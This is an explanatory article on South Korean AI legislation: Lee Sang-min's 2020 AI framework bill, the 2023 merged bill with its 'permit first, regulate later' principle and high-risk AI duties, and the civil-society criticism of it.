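# Lee Sang-min's AI Bill in South Korea's 21st National Assembly

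## The bill Lee Sang-min filed in July 2020

On 13 July 2020 the South Korean lawmaker Lee Sang-min (이상민) filed a bill on artificial intelligence (no. 2101823) in the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament. It was titled the bill on AI research and development, industry promotion and ethical responsibility (인공지능 연구개발 및 산업 진흥, 윤리적 책임 등에 관한 법률안). In February 2023 a subcommittee merged it with six other bills, but the Assembly had passed neither the original nor the merged bill when its term ended in May 2024.

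The bill matters mainly because it was the earliest proposal for a framework act on AI, a law that sets out principles, plans and institutions for a whole field and leaves much of the detail to later laws and decrees. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang Seung-yub, 2025) identifies it as the first such proposal and traces the debate over a framework act to the 21st National Assembly, which sat from 30 May 2020 to 29 May 2024. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* also dates the start of the effort to July 2020.

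Lee, a lawyer, was then in his fifth term. He represented a district of Yuseong, the part of Daejeon where many of the country's public research institutes are located, and belonged to President Moon Jae-in's Democratic Party. He left the party in December 2023 and joined its conservative rival, the People Power Party, the following month, before the bill lapsed.

Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report* (2020), a law firm's bulletin covering 13 to 17 July, lists a second bill under Lee's name, to promote the "research industry", meaning firms that carry out or manage research for others. Its rationale was that South Korea ranked around fifth in the world in research spending, with 59.8 billion dollars in 2016, but the existing statute covered only part of the industry. Lee wanted one law to cover all of it. His AI bill was based on much the same complaint.

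### How a bill moves through the Assembly

Both the government and members of the National Assembly can introduce bills. A member needs at least ten signatures, including their own. The first signatory is the lead sponsor, and Koreans usually identify a bill by the lead sponsor's name. Lee's AI bill had eleven sponsors, one more than the minimum.

The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee for its subject, in this case the science and ICT committee. The committee's staff write a review report, members hold a general debate, and a bill-review subcommittee then examines the text. If several bills cover the same subject, the subcommittee can merge them into a single alternative. If the full committee adopts the alternative, it drops the original bills and sends the new text forward in the committee's name. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then checks the bill's wording and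 consistency with other statutes before the plenary votes.

A bill can carry over between sessions of the same Assembly, but it lapses if it is still pending when the Assembly's four-year term expires. Lee's bill was "merged" in 2023 and still lapsed in 2024. The merged bill passed the subcommittee, but the full committee never adopted it in place of the originals, so Lee's bill remained formally pending.

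### The 2019 strategy and the bills before Lee's

Seven months before Lee filed the bill, the government announced that it wanted a law of this kind. On 17 December 2019 all its ministries jointly published a national AI strategy, which Shin & Kim's *정부 전 부처 합동 '인공지능(AI) 국가전략' 발표* (2019) summarises as three areas, nine strategies and 100 tasks. The three areas were building an AI ecosystem, spreading the use of AI, and making AI "human-centered". One aim was to make South Korea the world's third most competitive digital nation by 2030. The tone was confident, and the president's foreword to the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with an elderly man who collapsed before dawn, called to an AI speaker for help, and lived because the device alerted the rescue service.

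Under the strategy's heading of regulatory reform, the government promised to prepare a basic law on AI and to move the field to comprehensive "negative" regulation, under which the law lists what is forbidden and allows the rest.

The strategy offered much less on ethics. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) points out that the strategy called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms but did not specify what they should contain or how to apply them. The government filled that gap on 23 December 2020 with ethical standards made up of three principles and ten requirements, none of them legally binding. Lee had filed his bill, which had "ethical responsibility" in its title, five months earlier.

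Park and colleagues list six bills on AI and neighbouring technologies from the previous Assembly, the 20th, beginning in February 2017, so Lee's was not South Korea's first AI bill. Two of the six, filed in September and November 2019, had AI in their titles, which mentioned only developing the technology and promoting the industry. All six lapsed in May 2020. The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, a full revision of an older informatisation law, dated from June 2020 and took effect that December. This broader statute treated AI as one information technology among several. Lee's bill was new in that it was the first AI framework bill of the 21st Assembly and combined promotion with ethics in both its title and its text.

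In a decision on the November 2019 bill, the National Human Rights Commission warned that discrimination, surveillance and other rights violations could accompany the development of AI, and it urged the Assembly to write human rights protections into any law promoting AI. Park Cheol-eung reported the decision in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* at the start of June 2020, about six weeks before Lee filed his bill. The bill's stated aims match the request rather well, but none of these accounts connects the two, so it is unclear whether Lee was responding to the Commission.

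### What Lee wanted the bill to do

The fullest public description of the bill's purpose is the paragraph in the July 2020 bulletin. It begins by stating that South Korea recognised the importance of AI, but that public support for it was split among many centres, with different government bodies and individual industries acting separately, and that the existing system therefore needed reorganising.

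Lee's remedy was a national system for developing AI technology and promoting the AI industry. He expected it to speed up technical work and strengthen the industrial "ecosystem", the network of firms, research and support around the technology. The bill would also have the AI industry protect basic human rights and dignity, and prepare the country for AI's adverse effects, such as job losses. It also aimed to provide a legal basis for creating new value in the "fourth industrial revolution", the phrase Korean policymakers then used for AI, big data and connected devices.

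The other items in that bulletin make Lee's complaint about scattered support plausible. On 14 July, the day after he filed, the government announced its Korean New Deal, a recovery plan with 18.1 trillion won for a "data dam" and 9.7 trillion won for "intelligent (AI) government" up to 2025. On 15 July the science ministry met the telecom companies about a "data highway". On 16 July the financial regulators held the first meeting of their own working group on AI in finance. These initiatives don't prove waste or duplication, but a lawmaker who wanted a single national system could cite them as examples of scattered support.

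The rest of the bill's content is much less certain. Shin & Kim cite only Article 1, the purpose clause, and published accounts do not reproduce the other articles. The purpose clause alone does not establish how the bill defined AI, what plan it required of the government, which ministry or committee would have run the new system, or what support it offered to researchers and firms.

The same goes for "ethical responsibility", the most distinctive phrase in the title. In the bill's aims, the AI industry bears this responsibility, which concerns human rights and dignity. The aims do not show whether the duty fell on developers, companies selling AI services or users, or whether breaking it had any consequence. Lee's clause could have resembled either of two quite different Korean bills from 2021 that Park and colleagues describe. The July bill required developers only to "endeavor" to make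 AI trustworthy, with no sanction for failing, while the November bill placed specific legal obligations on developers and operators.

The law firm's bulletin reported penalties where they were central to a bill. Its entry on a subcontracting bill from the same week mentions surcharges of up to 5 percent of sales and damages of up to three times the loss. The entry on Lee's bill mentions no penalty, a faint clue that sanctions were probably not a main feature, though the later articles could still contain a minor fine.

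The bill also predates a change in Korean debate about AI harms. That change came after December 2020, when the start-up ScatterLab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young female student, and soon withdrew it amid complaints about discriminatory remarks and the misuse of private conversations. Park and colleagues date the main run of proposals to protect users from AI to 2021 and after. The European Union's AI bill, with its special duties for high-risk systems, also dates from 2021. The worries about dignity and jobs in Lee's statement belong to an earlier, more general discussion, and nothing in the statement resembles the later category of high-risk AI.

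### A catalogue record dated 2018

One archival record appears to date the bill two years earlier. The Australian National University's repository holds a Korean document catalogued as *Bill on AI, R&D and Ethical Responsibility (Korean)* (2018) and classed as draft legislation. The title is close to Lee's, missing only the words about promoting industry.

The 2018 date is probably a cataloguing mistake. Park and colleagues' list of 20th Assembly bills contains nothing from 2018, and no title on it mentions ethical responsibility. The repository added its record on 1 November 2022, when Lee's bill had been public for more than two years. An earlier draft may have existed without reaching the Assembly's register, since the list may be incomplete and the record includes no sponsor or bill number. But the record has too little detail to date Lee's bill to 2018, and both 양 and Park and colleagues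 give the date as 13 July 2020.

### Whether the bill said "permit first, regulate later"

Later arguments over Korean AI law centered on the principle of "permit first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제), under which companies may develop and release AI without prior approval and the state restricts it only if problems appear. The evidence suggests that this principle did not come from Lee, although his bill was one of the seven that went into the merged bill.

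*인공지능의 공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식(FATE)를 위한 입법논의 동향과 시사점* (Park So-young, 2023), a briefing for the Assembly's research service, lists Lee's bill among the seven bills but attributes the principle to the merged text. Park and colleagues trace the principle further back, to a December 2022 bill on fostering the AI industry and securing trust in it, whose drafters took the wording from a general statute on administrative regulation. Neither attributes the principle to Lee, and the published statement of his aims contains nothing like it.

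That does not prove that the words were absent from every article of his bill. The general idea was available to him, since the 2019 strategy had already promised negative regulation and the statute that supplied the later wording dates from 2018. But the documented wording can be traced from that statute to the bill of December 2022 and then to the merged bill, not through Lee's bill.

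## The merged bill of February 2023 and its rule of permitting first

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and ICT committee merged Lee's bill with six others and approved the result, the bill on fostering the AI industry and establishing a foundation for trust (인공지능산업 육성 및 신뢰 기반 조성에 관한 법률안). Lee's bill, by then two and a half years old, seems to have shaped the merged text far less than the newest of the seven, which the lawmaker Yoon Doo-hyun had filed on 7 December 2022.

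### The seven bills

Park So-young's briefing names the seven bills and their lead sponsors.

| Lead sponsor | Subject in the title | What the bill stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sang-min | AI research and development, industry promotion and ethical responsibility | One national system for research and industry, with ethical responsibility on the industry's side |
| Yang Hyang-ja | Fostering the AI industry | State support for firms, including tax relief and AI complexes |
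| Min Hyung-bae | Framework act on AI technology | Judging by the title, the technology itself |
| Jung Pil-mo | Fostering AI and establishing a foundation for trust | Judging by the title, promotion and trust together |
| Lee Yong-bin | AI | Judging by the title, the whole field |
| Yoon Young-chan | Algorithms and AI | Specific legal obligations on developers and operators |
| Yoon Doo-hyun | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust | Promotion, plus a duty to tell users about high-risk AI |

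Yang's bill has the most in common with Lee's. She announced it at the start of September 2020, less than two months after he filed his. Yoon Jamin reported in *Assemblywoman Yang Hyang-ja Proposes the "Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry"* that it would create an industry promotion committee under the Prime Minister, help firms with technology and equipment, cut their taxes and designate special AI complexes. It also included a duty to protect human rights.

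Like Lee, Yang complained that each ministry was pursuing AI separately. She cited a 2018 survey of 200 Korean companies in which 16 percent were preparing to adopt AI and 12.5 percent were using it. Her interest in AI complexes was partly local, since she represented a district of Gwangju, where an AI complex worth about 400 billion won was due to take shape by 2024.

The merged bill's title seems to combine phrases from earlier bills' titles. "Fostering the AI industry" is in both Yang's title and Yoon Doo-hyun's, and "establishing a foundation for trust" is in Jung's. The merged title leaves out the two most distinctive phrases in Lee's, "research and development" and "ethical responsibility".

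Comments from BSA (2023), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, are better evidence of Yoon Doo-hyun's influence than the title. BSA sent them to the committee and the science ministry on 13 February, the day before the vote. It commented on Yoon's bill because it understood that the consolidated bill would be based on it. BSA quoted several articles from his bill in full. They are a good guide to the merged bill, but not proof of its wording, since the subcommittee could still change them.

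### What the subcommittee's vote did

Some accounts overstate the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, an entry in an online policy tracker, reports that the full science and ICT committee passed the bill on 14 February, but also lists the bill as "under deliberation". Park So-young's account, written for the Assembly's own research service nearly five months later, in July 2023, is more reliable. It reports only that the bill had passed the bill-review subcommittee.

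Without the full committee's vote, the merged text had no legal force, so no company ever had to follow the provisions below.

### The basic plan, the AI committee and the ethics principles

Much of the merged bill was about promoting AI. Digital Policy Alert mentions a "Basic Plan for AI" and an "AI Committee" to guide the technology's development, and Park So-young describes the plan as the means of fostering the industry. In basic plans, which are common in Korean law, a ministry sets goals and measures for a period of years, and other public bodies are supposed to work within them.

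A plan and a committee could have resolved the complaint about scattered ministries, but only if the committee had authority over them. Yang had put her committee under the Prime Minister, presumably for this reason. Neither summary of the merged bill gives its committee's rank or powers.

The bill also provided a statutory basis for AI ethics principles. The government already had ethical standards from December 2020. Their ten requirements, as listed in the law firm Shin & Kim's June 2023 survey of AI bills, *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*, are human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, the public good, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. In February 2022 the science ministry added a checklist that companies could use to test themselves against all ten, and a development guide for the four that engineers could build into a system. All of this was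 voluntary for companies. A statutory basis would have given the principles more standing, but would not necessarily have made them binding, and neither Park So-young nor Shin & Kim mentions a penalty for departing from them.

### High-risk AI and the duties attached to it

The merged bill did impose duties on high-risk AI, meaning AI used in listed areas where it can seriously affect life, safety or rights. In Yoon Doo-hyun's bill, as the Korean version of BSA's comments reproduces it, the list covered AI used for:

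- supplying energy and drinking water
- providing health care
- medical devices
- managing nuclear materials and facilities safely
- analysing biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan screening and other decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations
- other purposes, set by presidential decree, with a major effect on safety, health or fundamental rights

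BSA's English version leaves out the words about investigations and arrests, which makes the biometric item look much broader than it was in Korean.

To count as high-risk, a system had to be on the list and also be likely to have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. BSA gave the example of payroll software at an energy or health-care company, which would not count as high-risk even though the company operates in a listed sector. The merged bill may have defined high-risk systems somewhat differently. Digital Policy Alert refers to criteria "including direct human connection and safety", which is compatible with Yoon Doo-hyun's definition but too brief to show whether the subcommittee kept his whole list.

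Under Article 26 of Yoon Doo-hyun's bill, a company unsure whether its system was high-risk could ask the science minister for confirmation. The minister had to respond, could take advice from an expert committee, and could publish guidelines with criteria and examples. Asking was optional, and the article did not prevent a company from launching without an answer.

Under Article 27, anyone offering a product or service that used high-risk AI had to tell users so in advance, in a way they could easily notice. Posting the information on the company's website or including it in the manual would be enough.

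The second duty, to take measures to ensure that high-risk AI was reliable, probably entered the bill during the merger. Shin & Kim report it in their June 2023 survey, but the Korean version of BSA's comments, written the day before the vote, describes it as something the final bill might add. Article 25 of Yoon Doo-hyun's own bill was milder and let the ministry support companies that chose to have their systems tested and certified.

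It is less clear who would have had to ensure reliability. Yoon Doo-hyun's bill put everyone doing business in the AI industry in a single category, the "AI business operator". BSA wanted separate categories for those who develop a system and those who deploy it, arguing that a developer often cannot know how a customer will train or use the product. Who has this duty matters a good deal in hiring, where one company usually builds the system and another uses it.

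### The wording of "permit first, regulate later"

According to Shin & Kim, the state would first allow AI research and development and the release of AI services, and would regulate only where a problem arose (문제가 생기는 경우에 한해). They then introduce the two duties for high-risk AI with "however" (다만).

Those duties were a fairly small exception, because they required a company to notify users and take certain measures but not to obtain permission. Digital Policy Alert reports that companies could develop AI without prior government approval. The bill would not have required a licence to sell either a hospital system or a video game, although medical-device law might still have required one for the hospital system.

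Any restriction would thus come after a problem had appeared, but it was unclear what counted as a problem. The term could mean an injury, a discriminatory result, a breach of another law or just a run of complaints. The law firm's summary does not identify an authority that could order a product off the market or a level of harm that would justify the order. The article itself may well have been more exact, since such a vague phrase would be hard to apply.

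Regulators using their powers under other laws would probably have imposed most of the restrictions on AI. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital-rights group Jinbonet, gives several examples of such regulation in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). The Personal Information Protection Commission penalised the maker of the Lee Luda chatbot under privacy law. The Fair Trade Commission fined the online shopping and search company Naver in 2020 for manipulating its shopping results, and fined Kakao in February 2023, the month of the merger, for tilting its taxi-dispatch algorithm towards its own taxis. In each case the regulator acted on a service already in use. South Korea's handling of AI was therefore already close to "permit first, regulate later", which the merged bill would have made an express principle.

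Some lawmakers wanted the state to know about products earlier. An amendment to the network law, filed on the day of the subcommittee's vote, would have required companies to report AI recommendation services to the broadcasting and communications regulator. Shin & Kim list it alongside the merged bill's opposing principle of permitting first.

### Where the principle came from

Yoon Doo-hyun's bill is the most likely source of the principle among the seven, but one piece of evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The law firm Shin & Kim lists the principle under bill no. 2118726 of 7 December 2022, which is his. But the title beside that number is the merged bill's, and the firm's summary includes the reliability duty, which BSA did not treat as part of his text. The firm probably summarised the merged bill under the number of Yoon's bill, which it developed from. If so, the entry shows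 that the merged bill contained the principle, but not whether Yoon's original did.

BSA's comments go through the definitions and several articles of Lee's bill without mentioning the principle, but an industry association had little reason to object to it, so the omission doesn't settle whether the principle came from his bill. The main evidence that it did is from Park, Cho and Lim, who trace the wording to his bill. No other account attributes it to any of the other six bills.

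The policy of permitting first predates the clause, since Oh, writing for APC, finds it in the 2019 strategy. According to Shin & Kim, the government favored it because it feared that a law centered on regulation would threaten the country's "AI sovereignty" while the United States and China were ahead. So Yoon Doo-hyun probably supplied the wording for a position the science ministry already held.

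### How the bill would have treated a system that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company builds a system that scores recorded job interviews, and a bank buys it to decide which applicants to invite for a second round. The example is realistic because, according to Oh, Korean employers took up AI recruitment after corruption scandals in public-sector hiring and during the pandemic. Oh adds that institutions adopted it without properly checking its risks or performance.

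The software company would not have needed approval before launching the system and selling it to the bank. It could have chosen to ask the minister whether the system was high-risk, but the answer was fairly obvious, because Yoon Doo-hyun's list included hiring and a rejected applicant loses a chance at a job. It could also have sought voluntary certification.

It would then have had to notify its users. Yoon Doo-hyun's bill defined a user as a person who receives an AI product or service, which here most naturally means the bank. A notice in the manual would have told the bank something it already knew. The applicants, whom the system judges, neither bought nor operated it, and the definition does not mention people who are merely subject to a system's decisions. The bank might still have had to notify them if it was providing them with a service, though a job interview is an unusual kind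 of service.

Lawmakers seem to have noticed the gap, or at least the need to inform job applicants. From March 2023 they filed three amendments to the fair hiring law, all listed by Shin & Kim, that would have required employers to tell applicants when they used AI. The same distinction appears in criticism of the later AI Basic Act. Kim Seong-i's *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview with the digital-rights advocate Chang Yeo-kyung, gives job applicants assessed by AI as an example of "affected persons", a group separate from users.

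The reliability duty would have mattered more to the applicants. Testing the system for bias would be an obvious way to meet it, given cases like the Amazon recruiting algorithm that favored men, which Park So-young cites. But Shin & Kim's summary gives only the general duty, without specifying whether the company had to test for bias, keep records or let anyone inspect the results, or whether the bank had to do any of this.

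Suppose the system does mark women down and the company never tested it. Oh, writing for APC, says the merged bill contained no penalties for providers and no remedies for people harmed by AI. He also writes that it did not oblige providers to control risks, which is hard to reconcile with the reliability duty unless he meant enforceable obligations. Nothing contradicts him on penalties and remedies. The company would have broken the law, but under this bill it probably would not have faced a penalty or had to compensate anyone.

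A rejected applicant would have had to rely on another law, the Personal Information Protection Act. As amended on 14 March 2023, it gives people a right to demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. Park So-young notes that this right covers decisions made by fully automated systems, so the case might have fallen outside it if a recruiter at the bank reviewed the scores and made the final choice. The applicant would also have needed to know that an AI system was involved. This is a serious difficulty under a rule that applies only after problems appear, because a rejection based on a biased score looks like any other to the applicant.

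### What the merged bill shared with Lee's

The merged bill and Lee's bill overlap in their broad aims. Both set out to strengthen the industry, and the merged bill's basic plan and committee correspond to Lee's national system. Its ethics principles and, less directly, its rules for high-risk AI roughly match his concern for rights and dignity. This overlap does not show that the subcommittee drew on his text in particular, because Yang's bill also had a committee, state support and a human-rights duty, and most of the seven titles referred to promoting AI.

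Nothing known of Lee's bill corresponds to the merged bill's more distinctive provisions, namely "permit first, regulate later", the list of high-risk uses, the notice to users and the duty to ensure reliability. The merged bill also seems to have dropped one of Lee's aims, preparing for job losses, since its published summaries do not mention it.

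## The objections of civil society and the replies

After the subcommittee's vote in February 2023, civil-society groups criticised the merged bill and asked the full science and ICT committee not to take it up. The digital-rights group Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, headed by Chang Yeo-kyung, left the fullest record of the campaign. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large watchdog group, and Minbyun, an association of human-rights lawyers, also criticised the bill.

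That record comes mainly from Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*. Some of them ran the campaign, so they are a good source for what the groups wanted but a weaker one for the ministry's motives. They mention Lee Sang-min only as one of several members who had proposed AI bills, and they don't criticise his bill. Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president, names no sponsors in his article for APC. There is no sign that any of the groups criticised Lee Sang-min's bill by name.

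Part of their complaint was about procedure. According to Chang and colleagues, the subcommittee acted suddenly and without enough public hearings for an entirely new law, and its minutes show no substantial debate on the main issues. BSA knew enough about the plan to submit comments the day before the vote, but the public had less information. In an article accepted in April 2024, Park and colleagues report that the original text was still undisclosed.

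The groups sent the committee an opinion paper. The science ministry answered it on 26 April 2023, and the groups replied with a rebuttal. Chang and colleagues believe the ministry was effectively directing the bill's content. The ministry's decision to answer a paper addressed to lawmakers fits that view.

### Who finds the harm

Under "permit first, regulate later", the state acts only after someone notices a problem. Writing for APC, Oh complains that Korean law did not oblige AI providers to control problems in advance, for example by checking data for bias, or to keep records that would help trace faults. Without such duties, the people harmed by a system are likely to be the first to notice a problem, though they may not notice it at all.

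The critics' best-known example was the Lee Luda chatbot. Park and colleagues recount that it attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month, and that its developer, ScatterLab, then suspended it and eventually scrapped the model. The privacy regulator opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed fines and corrective measures that April.

The Personal Information Protection Commission found that ScatterLab had taken user IDs and private messages from its other services without proper consent. The company had used them to train the chatbot's language model and as a stock of sentences for its replies. ScatterLab could not rely on a legal exception for scientific research with pseudonymised data (data stripped of direct identifiers), because it had not disguised the conversations well enough and because repeating whole sentences from them through a chatbot was not research.

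Supporters of permitting first could also point to this case, since the regulator acted within four months and ScatterLab launched a rebuilt version in October 2022. But the regulator could act only because privacy law already required consent before a company used the data. Park and colleagues describe the decision as concerning personal data, not the chatbot's discriminatory remarks. ScatterLab addressed the remarks with its own ethics principles and an abuse-detection model, and reported that 99.78 percent of the test version's output was non-toxic.

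The merged bill probably would not have changed much for general-purpose chatbots. They were not on Yoon Doo-hyun's list of high-risk uses, so neither the notice duty nor the reliability duty would have applied unless a presidential decree had added them to the list.

The government's main reply was that regulating too early could block useful technology to prevent harms that were not yet well defined. Its ethical standards of December 2020 aimed at "avoiding constraints on both AI R&D and industrial growth", and Park and colleagues write that South Korea raised similar doubts in international talks. This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules for unfamiliar products, but it is weaker against a general duty to test hiring systems for bias, because bias in hiring is a familiar harm.

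A law that permits AI first can also impose strict duties. In 2023 Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker from the ruling People Power Party, proposed a separate bill on AI responsibility and regulation. The Korea Times' *Legislation ministry seeks expanded role in setting rules for artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the bill divided AI into forbidden, high-risk and low-risk categories and made risk assessment mandatory for developers of high-risk systems. The bill also included criminal penalties for forbidden AI and a clause on permitting first, a combination that Park and colleagues find incongruous. The dispute over the merged bill therefore depended at least as much on its duties as on its slogan of permitting first.

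### Duties without penalties

The merged bill would have required providers of high-risk AI to notify users and take measures to make their systems reliable, and Digital Policy Alert lists protecting users among the bill's aims. Chang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they describe the bill as focused solely on promoting industry, with no provisions for controlling risk or making businesses responsible.

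Chang and colleagues make the point more carefully about a 2024 bill that they consider little different from the merged one. They write that its duties on high-risk AI were insufficient and that the lack of penalties limited their effect. This version of the objection fits the merged bill well, since that bill's reliability duty, at least in summary, was vague and carried no penalty.

SPC, a software trade body, also noted criticism that the bill lacked concrete rules in a 2023 report on AI regulation. It added that South Korea already had enough laws promoting AI, such as its software promotion act, but comparatively little legal regulation of it.

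According to Park and colleagues, industry objected to the bill's "stringent" requirements for high-risk AI, while civil society criticized it as too permissive. Both sides could have been sincere, since a vague duty offers the public little protection and still leaves companies unsure how to comply.

The industry case is clearest in BSA's *Act on Creating Foundation for Trust and Fostering Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which comments on Jung Pil-mo's bill, one of the seven. Jung's bill had much firmer rules for AI in what it called special areas:

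- Providers had to file a report with the science ministry on their technical and administrative safeguards when they intended to develop, make or distribute such a system.
- In some areas, nobody could base a final evaluation or decision on the system alone.
- People on the receiving end could ask for an explanation of how the system reached decisions, under rules that a presidential decree would set.

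BSA argued that the reporting duty amounted to an approval system. It doubted that the ministry could review the technical details of so many products and expected the burden to fall hardest on small and medium-sized firms and to discourage innovation. This was the strictest reading of the clause, since a duty to report does not necessarily require approval. BSA's objection to the ban on fully automated decisions was stronger, because the ban as written covered even a telecom company that used AI to choose the best route for internet traffic, which poses little danger to anyone.

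BSA also opposed turning the bill's ethical principles into enforceable law. It argued that no uniform standard exists for deciding when a system harms "the good of the whole community", and suggested requiring companies to run reasonable risk-management processes instead. So at least part of industry would have accepted an obligation to manage risk if it was tied to company procedures rather than broad moral terms.

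None of Jung's three rules appears in the published summaries of the merged bill. The subcommittee had a stricter bill among its seven but seems to have preferred Yoon Doo-hyun's milder one as a model.

### Remedies, and the hiring and airport cases

The groups also objected, apparently correctly, that the merged bill offered nothing to people already harmed by AI. The best reply is that other laws provided remedies, but the critics' two public-sector cases show that those remedies were patchy.

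One concern was the unchecked use of AI to recruit staff for public institutions. Oh, writing for APC, also leaves open whether AI hiring in private companies discriminates by gender, region or education. His evidence shows that checks were missing but does not prove discrimination. Still, a rejected applicant who suspected bias would have had little to base a complaint on.

In April 2021 the interior ministry released a draft guide for public bodies on adopting AI, which called for an ethics review at the planning stage and monitoring for malfunctions once a system was in use. Chang and colleagues found that the ministry had not adopted the guide by the end of 2024. Separate guidelines told agencies to "strive" to let people refuse an AI service, object to it or demand an explanation, but they covered only online government services and not an institution's own recruitment.

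Privacy law is stronger because, besides the right to an explanation, it gives people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The law excludes automated administrative decisions, reportedly because people can already contest those under administrative law. Partly automated decisions are harder to challenge. Chang and colleagues cite Serbia, where social workers had to review the results of an automated welfare register. One woman lost her benefits because donations for her daughter's funeral had counted as income, and people who lost support could not get an explanation from the social workers.

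In the other case, the justice ministry and the science ministry gave face data to private developers for an AI upgrade of the immigration system at Incheon Airport. Oh writes that the data covered 170 million people, both Koreans and foreigners. That is more than three times South Korea's population, so the figure must include many foreign travellers or count some people more than once. He writes that the ministries acted without consent, and Chang and colleagues add that the ministries lacked a proper legal basis.

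The merged bill would probably have helped little in this case. The harm came from handing over the data, which is mainly a matter for privacy law, and Yoon Doo-hyun's list covered biometric analysis only in criminal investigations and arrests. Yoon Young-chan's bill, another of the seven, was broader. Park and colleagues reproduce its high-risk categories, which included biometric identification in general as well as immigration, asylum and border control. It also gave users rights and made relief for damage a basic principle. As with Jung's rules, the subcommittee appears to have left out the stronger provisions.

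### The science ministry as promoter and supervisor

Under Yoon Doo-hyun's bill, the science minister would have both supported AI companies and decided, when asked, whether their products were high-risk. The groups doubted that one ministry could do both jobs. Chang and colleagues record that the groups questioned whether a ministry inclined towards promoting industry should be in charge under the 2024 bill. The objection applies equally to the merged bill, and the airport case strengthens it because the ministry had helped to supply the data.

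The ministry's expertise counted in its favor. Since 2020 it had run expert groups on AI legislation, covering personal data, copyright, credit information and the classification of risks. Lee Wan-kyu, the minister of government legislation, conceded to The Korea Times in October 2023 that his own officials needed to learn more about the technology, but he also wanted a new division in his ministry for AI bills and other cross-sector legislation. That division would have involved another part of government without creating the independent supervisor the civil society groups wanted.

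The ministry's public statements did little to reassure activists. In July 2024, after the merged bill had lapsed, the ministry's second vice minister, Kang Do-hyun, told an interviewer that he expected the proposed AI law to support innovation rather than impose restrictions (Yoo, 2024, *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex*). In 2026, activists were still complaining, in an interview in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, that the ministry and its agencies were reviewing AI's effects on human rights internally, without consulting the National Human Rights Commission.

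### Would early regulation have weakened Korean firms?

Most of the replies reflected a concern about competition. According to Oh's article for APC, industry, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers argued that the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that South Korea should not rush to follow. Naver and Kakao were building large AI models, and public opinion strongly favored domestic technology companies. Oh is describing his opponents, who he says had used the same argument against privacy rules and the regulation of large platforms.

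The argument that regulation would help foreign rivals has some force, because compliance costs are largely fixed and so weigh more on a small Korean developer than on a large American one. But it is strongest for expensive duties, and the merged bill had few of those. A company could meet the notice requirement with a line in the manual, for example, and doing so would be very unlikely to lose it the market to a foreign rival.

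Lee Wan-kyu drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern. He told The Korea Times that a country leading an industry should also lead in setting that industry's rules, since exporting is harder under rules that others have written. BSA had made a related point in its 2021 comments, which recommended studying international approaches to trustworthy AI so that Korean developers would remain competitive abroad. Neither asked for strict regulation, but both arguments weaken the idea that a country gains simply by waiting.

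The sponsors' replies are harder to find, perhaps because the subcommittee debated little. Chang and colleagues report that by December 2024 the government, both main parties and the major newspapers agreed that the AI industry needed more support to compete.

### The Human Rights Commission's opinion

The critics had an ally in the National Human Rights Commission, a state body whose recommendations are not binding. In 2020 it had asked for human-rights protections in AI legislation, and in May 2022 it issued guidelines on developing and using AI. According to Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, it recommended the guidelines to the prime minister and the relevant ministers, and asked the prime minister to coordinate the ministries' AI policies.

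On 21 August 2023 the Commission gave the Speaker of the Assembly its opinion on the AI bill. According to Chang and colleagues, the Commission said the Assembly should remove "permit first, regulate later" and add provisions to prevent and regulate discrimination and other rights violations, including human rights impact assessments (studies of whom a system could harm and how). Park and colleagues date the decision to July, so the Commission probably adopted it that month and sent it in August. They cite its criticism that proposals meant to prevent AI risks also tolerated them, by preferring later regulation or leaving out necessary sanctions.

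The Commission's support gave the objections more official weight, but its judgement was not entirely independent. Oh acknowledges in his APC article that Jinbonet activists took part in the research for the 2022 guidelines and helped develop the Commission's impact assessment tool.

Chang and colleagues write that the Assembly completely ignored the Commission's opinion. The ministry eventually conceded half of it by removing the permit-first clause from its revised bill. It presented the revision as a response to civil society but did not add the stronger duties on business that the groups had demanded. Chang and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, the ministry told companies it had "minimally incorporated" the opposing views.

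Removing the clause would have cut the bill's most provocative phrase but changed little in practice, because companies still would not have needed approval to release a product.

### The groups' own proposals

Well before the merger, on 24 May 2021, 120 organisations issued a joint declaration on AI policy, human rights, safety and democracy. This was less than a month after the privacy regulator's decision on Lee Luda, and Lee's bill had been pending for ten months. According to APC, the groups called for an AI law that would provide a national supervision system, transparency and participation, the assessment and control of risks, and a way for people to obtain redress. The declaration implies that they wanted more than the pending bills offered, but it does not amount to a criticism of Lee's bill in particular.

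During 2023 Jinbonet and other digital-rights groups turned these demands into a draft bill. They studied the positions of European civil society, the EU's data protection bodies and the European Parliament, while allowing for differences between the Korean and European legal systems. On 22 November 2023 they presented the draft to a wider group of activists and experts at an APC-funded forum. They wanted a law that would prevent harm from AI and provide remedies when harm occurred.

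The civil society groups did not expect the 21st Assembly to discuss AI bills fully before the April 2024 election, and planned to take their draft to the next Assembly. On 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul, Minbyun's digital committee issued a joint statement urging South Korea and other governments to adopt solid international rules to protect people's safety and rights.

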